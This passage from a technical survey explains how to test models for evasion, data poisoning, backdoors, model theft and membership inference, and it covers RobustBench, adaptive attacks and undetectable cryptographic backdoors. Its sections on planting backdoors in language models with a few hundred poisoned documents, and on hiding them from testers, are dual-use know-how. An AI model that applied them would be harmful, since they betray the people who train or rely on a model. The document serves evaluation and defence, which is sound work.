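| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same result on Madry and colleagues' model, which comes from adversarial training, but very different results on the others. The cross-entropy attack rarely succeeds against Pang and colleagues' model, which has no robustness against the targeted searches. On Xiao and colleagues' model, FAB doesn't break a single photograph, while Square Attack does better than all the gradient attacks despite having the least access to the model. Someone who tested each model with only one of the four attacks could easily have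 ranked Pang and colleagues' model first.

Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable attack across the 49 models. It never left robust accuracy more than 12 percentage points higher than the best attack on the same model did. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used the AutoAttack suite to build *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers. They run the suite on submitted models independently of the people who trained them. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is now the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind.

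Scores on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard have risen slowly. The best model in Croce and Hein's tests at the same budget had a robust accuracy of 59.53%, and the leader in 2021 had 66.56%. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list with only three entries, ranks a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues first with 71.1%, so the record is at least that high. If it is close to that figure, the best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under changes most people would barely notice.

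Making models robust also still reduces their accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* compares robust models with conventionally trained ones, which RobustBench doesn't list, and finds that the newest robust models have narrowed the gap in ordinary accuracy. The gap remains substantial, particularly on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

RobustBench, the most widely used standard test, excludes models that have mostly zero gradients, use randomness when they classify an input, or solve an optimisation problem for every input. Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust, and that no standard test measures such models reliably. The rule on gradients also excludes random forests, for which zero gradients are normal and not a trick, so the test is standard only for neural networks with usable gradients.

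AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even on the permitted models. Square Attack beat the gradient attacks on Xiao and colleagues' model, which made Croce and colleagues suspicious because attacks with more access to the model should do at least as well. They ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The suite now prints a warning whenever Square Attack reduces the robust accuracy left by the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 points.

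### How a weak attack makes a model look safe

A robust accuracy of 80% can mean that the model resists most attacks or that the attack didn't work. Carlini and colleagues' checklist contains several ways to tell these apart without knowing the true figure. They are metamorphic relations like those used for models, except that here they test the attack:

- A larger budget must never lower the success rate.
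- An attack with many steps must do at least as well as one with a single step.
- Doubling the number of steps should make no difference. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
- Gradient attacks should beat attacks that use only outputs, and both should beat random noise.
- With no limit on the budget, the attack must succeed on every input.

Some reported robust accuracies are too high to be possible. If an attacker may change every colour value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any photograph into the same plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. Guessing among ten equally common classes gives 10% accuracy, so a test that reports 40% robust accuracy under this limit has a broken attack.

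Most of these checks also work for other kinds of model. Doubling the queries of a label-based attack or removing the budget is as easy with a random forest as with an image network. But Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mindlessly, because a worthless defence can satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences don't.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues automated part of this work in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021). They describe six ways gradient attacks fail and give a measurable sign and a fix for each.

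| What goes wrong | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model blocks the gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation gives an error | Replace the blocking part with a simple approximation when calculating the gradient |
| The gradient is mostly noise | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more | Average the loss over many random changes |
| The attack finds a working input but returns a later one that fails | An earlier step succeeded and the final one didn't | Keep the best input from the whole run |
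| The attack stops too early | The loss still improved noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| The attack works only on a surrogate | The surrogate errs and the model under test doesn't | Include the whole defence in the surrogate and the loss |
| The search gets stuck | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The third failure is an ordinary programming mistake, which Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. In one evaluation, the attack found and then discarded a working input for 33% of the images.

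Pintor and colleagues applied the repairs to seven defences that other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. The robust accuracy of a defence that blocked the gradient fell from 95% to 1%. That of a group of networks, which its designers had attacked with only 10 steps, fell from 48% to zero after 100 steps. As a control, they examined sound evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained network, and no indicator gave a warning. They used 100 images per model, so a difference of one or two percentage points is only one or two images.

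Pintor and colleagues then checked six more recent defences with the two forms of Auto-PGD. On every model, the attack got stuck on at least two of ten inputs, even with an unlimited budget. They conclude that the published figures for these models are unreliable. This goes a little further than the evidence, because they didn't build better attacks for these six models, and the full suite has two other attacks that might not get stuck. The failures show that a stronger attack might lower the figures, but not by how much.

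The indicators require gradients and a record of every attack step, so they are easier to apply to neural networks than to decision trees. Pintor and colleagues also used them on two malware detectors and a model that recognises spoken keywords. They stress that an evaluation without warnings does not prove robustness, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

### Comparing attacks with each other

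A tester also has to choose which attacks to include. Papers that introduce new attacks usually report better results than earlier attacks achieved, but they use different models, settings and numbers of queries. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, in more than 800 configurations, with the same query limit. They counted each output calculation and each gradient calculation as a query, because a limit on steps would favour attacks that do more computation per step.

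Their measure, optimality, compares an attack's security evaluation curve with the curve obtained by keeping the smallest change that any attack found for each input:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}}$$

Here *A* is the area under the attack's curve, *A*<sup>*</sup> is the area under the best combined curve, ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack, and ε<sub>0</sub> is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero. An attack scores 1 if it always matches the smallest known change and 0 if it finds nothing within ε<sub>0</sub>.

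For the four stop signs, the combined distances are 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, so *A*<sup>*</sup> is 0.55 and ε<sub>0</sub> is 0.9. Suppose an attack finds changes of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 for the first three photographs and nothing for the fourth. The area up to 0.9 is (0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.675, and the optimality is (0.9 − 0.675) / (0.9 − 0.55), or about 0.64.

Cinà and colleagues found that only a few attacks clearly outperformed the rest. They also found five programming errors, and different implementations of the same attack gave different results. Readers of a test report therefore need to know whose code the tester ran, as well as the attack and its settings (such as "PGD, 100 steps").

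The score is relative to the attacks in the comparison. If all 102 implementations miss the same weakness in a model, the best of them still scores close to 1.

### Adaptive attacks

The main objection to any fixed suite is that a designer can, deliberately or by accident, build a defence that defeats only the attacks in it, such as the four in AutoAttack. A tester designs an adaptive attack, by contrast, after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except a replaceable secret such as a key.

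One defence that Pintor and colleagues tested compresses every picture as a JPEG before classifying it, which tends to remove small alterations. Compression has no useful gradient, so the defence's designers had attacked the network without it and then submitted the altered pictures to the full system. Pintor and colleagues reconstructed the defence with another layer that obstructs gradients, and the system still classified 74% of the pictures correctly under this attack. Auto-PGD, used in the same way, left at least 51% correctly classified. The figure fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues included the compression in the attack, using an approximation wherever they needed a gradient, and aimed for confident errors.

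Designers who test their defences with adaptive attacks can still make those attacks too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had all tried to test them adaptively, and got past every one. Some strategies worked on several defences, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

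Adding more defences doesn't avoid the problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested several combinations of weak defences, including a group of detectors, against adaptive attacks and found the combinations hardly stronger than the individual defences. For language models, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks can get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

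Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as a replacement for adaptive evaluation. Croce and colleagues invite adaptive evaluations of the models on RobustBench and publish the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. Carlini and colleagues consider non-adaptive tests necessary but of "very limited utility". AutoAttack's record suggests that this is too harsh for a good suite of attacks. Without any tailoring, it exposed large overestimates of robustness that the designers' own tests had missed, and a defence that fails it needs no further study. But Carlini and colleagues are right about defences that pass, because a pass can mean very little, as the thirteen defences show.

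### How much independence survives

An adaptive test lacks some of the uniformity that makes a fixed suite attractive, because the attack algorithm changes. How much it changes depends on the defence. Testers can still use the same process, threat model, input-by-input combination of results, security evaluation curve and most of the same sanity checks for every model.

Suppose the owner of a random forest starts rounding its scores to whole numbers to frustrate random search. A tester who knows this can switch to a label-based attack, which works on any classifier. The tester adapts by choosing a different model-independent method. Getting through the JPEG defence took more work, because someone had to open the system, find the compression step and write code to approximate it, and that code is useless on a forest.

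Attackers can sometimes adapt to a defence without access to the model's internals. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive attackers of varying strength who have only black-box access. Such tests suit an outside auditor who may read a description of the defence but can't inspect the weights.

Software can do some of the tailoring. Pintor and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, by Yao and colleagues, which tries many combinations of attacks, settings and losses on each model. It finds somewhat more errors than AutoAttack but takes much more computation. It can choose only among the options its designers supplied, so a person would still have to work out how to attack a defence that requires a new idea.

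The main requirement is that person's time. Carlini and colleagues mention a study of defences from a 2018 conference in which the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. An organisation that tests its own models already has them running and can spend that time on the attacks.

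## Testing for poisoned training data and backdoors

The attacks in AutoAttack change only a model's inputs. A poisoning attack changes the model itself through its training data, and the inputs that the model later gets wrong can be ordinary ones. A test for poisoning therefore has to include training. This makes it slow, because each attempt may require training a new model, but the same procedure works on nearly any model that learns from data.

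*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes cases from outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users. A group of extremists poisoned Google's image search by submitting pictures of portable ovens on wheels tagged "Jewish baby strollers".

### What the attacker wants

Untargeted poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate, lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output only on chosen inputs, such as photographs of the stop sign at one junction. A backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a sign, so the attacker has to tamper with both the training data and the input.

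In work on poisoning, "targeted" usually has its older sense, in which the attacker chooses the input to be misclassified and may or may not also choose the wrong label.

| What happens to the traffic-sign classifier | Does the attacker choose the input? | Does the attacker choose the label? |
|---|---|---|
| It gets worse at reading all signs | No | No |
| It reads as many signs as possible as "speed limit 80" | No | Yes |
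| It misreads the stop sign at one junction in some way | Yes | No |
| It reads the stop sign at one junction as "speed limit 80" | Yes | Yes |
| It reads any sign with a yellow sticker as "speed limit 80" | Only the trigger | Yes |

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) uses "targeted" for attacks that specify both the victim and the wrong class in advance. A tester's success criterion needs to include both.

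### Retraining and measuring

The basic test is the same for all three goals. The tester trains a model on clean data and records how it behaves, then adds a stated share of poisoned examples, trains a new model from scratch and compares the two. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) stress in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that both models need the same training procedure. A model that trains for fewer steps may be less accurate for that reason alone, and the tester would wrongly attribute the loss to the poison.

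For untargeted poisoning, the result is the drop in accuracy. Finding the most harmful poison is a problem with two levels:

$$\max_{D_p}\ L(V,w^*)\quad\text{where}\quad w^*=\arg\min_{w} L(D\cup D_p,\,w)$$

Here *D* is the clean training data, *D*<sub>p</sub> the poison, *w* the model's weights, *V* a separate set of clean examples and *L* the loss. The owner trains the model to find the weights *w*\* that best fit the mixed data, and the attacker looks for the poison that makes those weights perform worst on *V*. Testing each candidate poison would require a full training run, so trial and error is far too slow. Lu and colleagues instead estimate how the trained weights would respond to a change in the poison, and use the estimate to train a second network that produces all the poisoned images at once.

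With 3% poisoned data, their attack lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10. Putting wrong labels on the same share of images lowered accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points, so someone who tested only wrong labels would have thought the network was almost immune to poisoning.

An older attack had worked on a set of 1,000 handwritten digits. When Lu and colleagues ran it against a convolutional network trained on the full dataset, it took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. Another attack raised the same network's accuracy by 0.42 points. Changes this small may be due to chance, so a tester should train the model on clean data several times to measure how much its accuracy varies.

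An untargeted attack can also damage properties other than accuracy. Cinà and colleagues mention "sponge" poisoning, which makes a model slower to answer. A tester has to measure response times to notice it.

For targeted poisoning, the result is the share of trials in which the chosen input gets the chosen label. The attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues study each have one victim image, so every trained model gives a single yes or no. Their test of an attack usually consists of 100 trials, each with its own retraining. If *p* is the observed success rate and *N* the number of trials, the standard error is

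$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$$

If 26 of 100 trials succeed, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 20% or 32%. An evasion test can attack 1,000 photographs on one trained model, which gives a much more precise figure for less work.

A backdoor test needs several measures. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) uses three in some of its experiments. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that activate the backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and it shows whether the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger or also to similar phrases.

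The success rate means nothing without the other figures. A classifier that reads every sign as "speed limit 80" has a success rate of 100% on signs with a yellow sticker, but it is broken rather than backdoored. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reports a case of this kind. A language model that had trained on poisoned data gave the attacker's response to 30% of inputs with the trigger, and also to 30% of inputs without it. Kaneko combines the two rates as

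$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{success rate}+1-\text{false alarm rate})$$

which gives (0.30 + 1 − 0.30) / 2 = 0.50 here, no better than tossing a coin. The tester should also try the trigger on the clean model. A large sticker may confuse a classifier that nobody has poisoned, and those errors do not belong in the backdoor's success rate.

### Why an accuracy test misses targeted poisoning and backdoors

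Suppose a classifier reads 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, and targeted poisoning makes it misread one of those 9,500. Its accuracy falls from 95.00% to 94.99%. Lu and colleagues ran their own attack on ResNet-18 three times, and the results had a standard deviation of 0.03 points, so nobody would notice a drop of 0.01 points. If the targeted photograph is not in the test set, the measured accuracy does not change.

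A backdoor is even harder to detect. If none of the 10,000 signs has a yellow sticker, the backdoor never activates and accuracy stays at 95.00%.

When a company pays someone else to train its model, good accuracy doesn't show that the model is free of poisoning. Cinà and colleagues point out that a malicious trainer has to keep accuracy high, because the customer will check it before accepting the model. They consider untargeted poisoning that lowers accuracy unworkable in this setting, because it would fail that check.

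Testers can use retraining to learn how easily someone could poison a training process, but not whether a finished model has already been poisoned, because they then don't know the victim input or the trigger.

### How success rates depend on the setup

Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original tests of four well-known attacks on image classifiers, then changed one part of the setup at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, each target a single photograph, and the other two install backdoors.

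Feature collision shows how an attacker can poison a data set without changing any labels. The attacker takes a picture of, say, a frog and alters it until a network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a chosen aeroplane:

$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

where *x*<sub>b</sub> is the frog, *x*<sub>t</sub> the aeroplane, *f* the part of the network that computes the representation, and β a weight that keeps the picture looking like a frog. The label "frog" is still correct. A model that trains on such pictures learns that this region of its internal representation means "frog", and the aeroplane lies in the same region. A random forest computes no such representation, so this attack algorithm is not model-independent even though the retraining test is.

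In settings close to the original ones, the four attacks succeeded in 69% to 92% of trials, but small changes reduced these rates sharply. When the victim's training included random crops and mirror images, which is routine for image networks, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. The rate for one of the backdoors fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used ResNet-18 instead of an older network. Mirroring the aeroplane picture at the time of use reduced feature collision's success rate to 7%, which suggests that the attack would rarely work on a physical object seen from changing angles.

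The original papers also used few trials, in some cases 30 or 50, and often used the same pair of classes throughout. Some of the supposedly natural-looking poisons were visibly distorted.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with fixed rules. Poisoned images make up 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10, and no colour value may change by more than about 3% of its range. In the transfer tests, the victim takes a network already trained on other images and trains only its last layer on 2,500 pictures. The attacker either knows this network or must prepare the poison on a different one. In the remaining test, the victim trains the whole network from scratch. The table gives success rates in percent, including those for two newer attacks aimed at single photographs.

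| Attack | Close to original setup | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 22 | 7 | 1.33 |
| Convex polytope | 88 | 33 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69 | 10 | 9.5 | 2.67 |
| Bullseye Polytope | – | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26 |

An attacker who knows the network can do well with Bullseye Polytope, but its success rate drops to a tenth when the network is unknown. Most attacks almost never work against a model trained from scratch, but training from scratch does not make a model safe. Witches' Brew succeeded in about a quarter of these trials, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% on TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs. As with evasion, a low success rate can come from a weak attack. The benchmark also allows only changes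 too small to alter what the picture shows, a restriction that does not apply to an attacker who can mislabel the data.

Schwarzschild and colleagues questioned the usual practice of stating the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. When they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, the attacks' success rates changed with no consistent pattern. Two tests that poison the same percentage of the data may therefore not be comparable.

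### Counting poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples is a better measure than the percentage, at least for language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, some models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest of these saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Other models of the two smallest sizes received half or twice as many tokens per parameter. Each model received 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, regardless of its size.

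Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attacker chooses a specific trigger but doesn't control what the gibberish contains. Someone could use an attack like this to make a service fail on certain documents.

Gibberish output also makes it easy to tell whether an attack worked. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase ended above 200 for models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

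The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. A tester who started from 0.1% and found that the attack worked would have overestimated the attacker's effort by a factor of about 600.

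Two further experiments gave similar results for attacks in which the attacker chooses the effect. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and the model behaved normally after phrases that resembled the trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned a chat model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

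The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and a more complicated behaviour may need more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant, so their result does not show how often a backdoor would still work in a finished product.

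### Backdoors that no efficient black-box test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be impossible for an organisation that receives a finished model to detect a backdoor in it. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

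The construction uses digital signatures, which are strings that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats most of the application as the message and some unimportant digits as the signature. An ordinary application has an invalid signature, so the classifier produces its normal decision. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the answer instead.

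To find the backdoor with queries, the bank would have to produce a valid signature without the key. Suppose the signature has 128 binary digits and only one pattern is valid for each application. A tester who tried a billion patterns a second for the age of the universe would have roughly one chance in a trillion of guessing the valid one.

According to the theorem, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be given a backdoor that no efficient black-box test can detect. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography relies on them. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the training or the finished model. An outsider who only adds poisoned documents to a data set cannot install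 a signature checker this way.

The checker can be added to any classifier, so the attack, like the tests it defeats, does not depend on model type. The attack also undermines tests for evasion. If a company added the backdoor to a classifier that withstands every small change to its inputs, every input would then have a small change that flips the answer, but no efficient black-box test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original.

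Access to the weights may help testers find the signature backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise the checker within the model. But they also prove a stronger theorem for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker trains such a network on the right data with the right algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can find this backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who sees one altered input together with the original can work out the key. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker can hide a backdoor equally well in an ordinary deep network.

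Kaneko shows that poisoning through labels alone cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it with poisoned data.

Experiments on four language models supported this. With a simple secret rule and 10,000 examples that contained the trigger, one model learned the backdoor with an accuracy of 0.91, and the defender's copy also reached 0.91. With a rule built to be hard to learn, both stayed near 0.50. However, the defender needs example inputs that contain the trigger, which someone testing a finished model usually lacks. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule from examples and doesn't guarantee that a tester will discover the backdoor.

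### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) partly answer the 2022 theorem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They show that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, and they compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The method builds on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. A user wants 7 + 5, which may be one of the bad inputs, so the user picks a random number, say 30, and asks for 7 + 30 = 37, then 5 − 30 = 75 (modulo 100), and finally 37 + 75 = 12. The chance that at least one of the three answers is wrong is at most about 45%. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common final answer makes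 an error very unlikely.

A backdoored model is right on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker has chosen. One defence replaces a suspicious input with several random ones that each look like ordinary data, queries the model on those, and calculates the answer from the results. The attacker can't know in advance which inputs the defence will use. The defence needs only black-box access, and it works even where a black-box search for the backdoor would fail.

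The calculation requires a known relation between the right answers for different inputs, as there is in addition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their results for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. They make these assumptions about the task but none about the model, which the attacker may have altered in any way. A loan decision might roughly follow a linear formula, but nobody has shown that the correct labels of road-sign photographs have such a structure.

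Randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over random changes to the input, needs less structure but offers less protection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proposed a version of it, but warned that it fails if the attacker can make larger changes than the smoothing allows for. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near a chosen one. The average over those inputs is then wrong too, while accuracy on the bank's other customers hardly changes.

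## Testing for model theft and leaks of training data

Unlike evasion and poisoning, attacks that aim to obtain information can succeed even if the model never makes a mistake. Copying a model and recovering its training data need different tests, but both can be called "extraction", and *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats training-data recovery as a form of model extraction.

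### Copying a model through its answers

To test for model theft, the tester sends inputs to the model, trains a copy on its answers, and compares the two models on new inputs. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines such a test by a query budget, a validation set, and the level of agreement that counts as success. The test can be used on any classifier that returns labels, including a random forest.

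Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two measures of the copy:

$$\text{accuracy}=\Pr[\hat h(x)=y]\qquad\text{fidelity}=\Pr[\hat h(x)=h(x)]$$

Here *ĥ* is the copy, *h* the model under test and *y* the true label. Suppose a classifier decides 90 of 100 loan applications correctly. A copy that decides all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 90%, because it doesn't reproduce the original's ten mistakes. A copy that gets ten other applications wrong instead has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 80%. A thief who wants to sell a rival service needs accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to study the copy to plan further attacks on the original, although a rough copy can be enough for evasion attacks.

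A fidelity of 93% may be close to the highest a trained copy can reach. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, but the best copy reached only 93.4% because training involves randomness. An owner can estimate this limit by training the same model twice and measuring how often the two versions agree.

The hardest goal is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues note that such attacks need techniques specific to the model, whereas accuracy and fidelity attacks usually rely on generic learning. For instance, one attack recovers a decision tree by tracing its paths, and their own recovers the weights of a two-layer network from very precise outputs. They also prove that some networks would take too many queries to copy exactly. A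 network only 30 units wide can contain behaviour that takes about 10<sup>24</sup> queries to find if each input value has 256 levels. No known method can efficiently check in general whether two networks always agree, even with both sets of weights. A tester can therefore report fidelity on a sample of inputs, but can rarely claim equivalence.

### Deciding whether a record was in the training data

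*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the test for membership inference as a game. The tester trains a model on some of the available records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training set (a member) or one from outside it. The attacker may query the model and must guess whether the record is a member.

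The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack identifies as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Many papers report only balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and 1 − FPR. Kaneko used the same calculation for backdoors.

Balanced accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose a clinic trained a model on 10,000 patients, and an attack identifies 100 of them with certainty but tosses a coin for everyone else. Its TPR is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 and its FPR is 0.5, so its balanced accuracy is 50.25%. An attack with a 50.25% chance of being right for each person gets the same score, but the attacker learns almost nothing about anyone. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the first attack scores about 1% and the second about 0.1%.

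The clinic example also shows how untargeted and targeted goals differ in membership inference. A blackmailer willing to expose any patient has 100 potential victims. Someone who wants to know about one particular patient has only a 1% chance of getting a certain answer, if all patients are equally exposed. Exposure usually varies, because unusual records tend to have a larger effect on a model. A clinic worried about a famous patient therefore has to test that patient's record.

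The simplest attack predicts that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tested this attack, an older one that makes predictions only for unusual photographs, and their own Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Unusual photographs only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
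| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on unusual photographs has the lowest balanced accuracy of the three, but unlike the low-loss attack, it can identify some members with confidence. A low loss often means only that the photograph is easy to classify.

LiRA corrects for this by training reference models, also called shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. It converts each model's confidence *p* in the correct label to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and fits one normal distribution to each half. It then divides the likelihood of the tested model's converted confidence under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. For example, models might typically give a photograph 0.99 if they trained on it and 0.90 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 on the converted scale. If the tested model gives it 0.99, the photograph is about 18 times as likely to have been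 in the training data as not, given even odds beforehand. For an easy photograph that gets about 0.99 either way, a confidence of 0.99 isn't evidence that the model trained on it.

The attack needs scores, the record with its label, and data for training the reference models. It should also work on a random forest, although the tester would have to cap the confidence when every tree votes the same way, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The main difficulty is the computation needed to train the reference models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 of them on CIFAR-10, each of which took six minutes to train, or about 26 hours in total if trained one after another. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still calls such retraining the primary obstacle to using these attacks in routine privacy tests.

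### What replaces the score in a generative network

Membership tests on a GAN need a substitute for the classifier's score. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017), the first membership attack on generative models, used the score from a discriminator, which often becomes too confident about the images it trained on. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025) describes the procedure for a tester who has the discriminator. The tester scores every candidate, ranks them, and labels the top *n* as members, where *n* is the size of the training set. A tester without the discriminator can train a second GAN on the first one's output and use the second GAN's discriminator.

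An attack can also use distance as the score. If a generator has memorised a face, some of its images should be unusually close to the original photograph. A Monte Carlo attack generates thousands of random faces and measures how close they are to that photograph. According to *privGAN* (2020), all attacks then known that used only the generator relied on distance. They have a weakness similar to that of the low-loss attack, because an ordinary-looking face will have close neighbours whether or not the person was in the data.

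*GAN-Leaks* (2019) sorts attacks on GANs by the attacker's access to the input random numbers, the generator and the discriminator. An attacker who controls the random numbers can search for the ones that best reproduce a photograph instead of waiting for a close match to appear by chance. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) counts attacks with full access to the discriminator among the most effective. A test that uses only generated images may therefore understate what someone could learn from a stolen discriminator.

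Some attacks test whether a group of records was used in training, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) calls set membership inference or co-membership inference. This goal lies between exposing any person in the data and exposing one chosen person. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a company trained a model on its 500 scans. Each scan may give only weak evidence, but combining the evidence from all of them can give a clearer answer.

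### Membership inference on language models

A language model gives a probability to every token of a text, so a tester who can see these probabilities can use them to score how likely the text is to be a member of the training data. Choosing non-members for comparison is harder. Many tests used texts published after the model's training data ended, which differ from the members in topic and wording. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, describe work showing that a simple word-counting classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly without querying the model.

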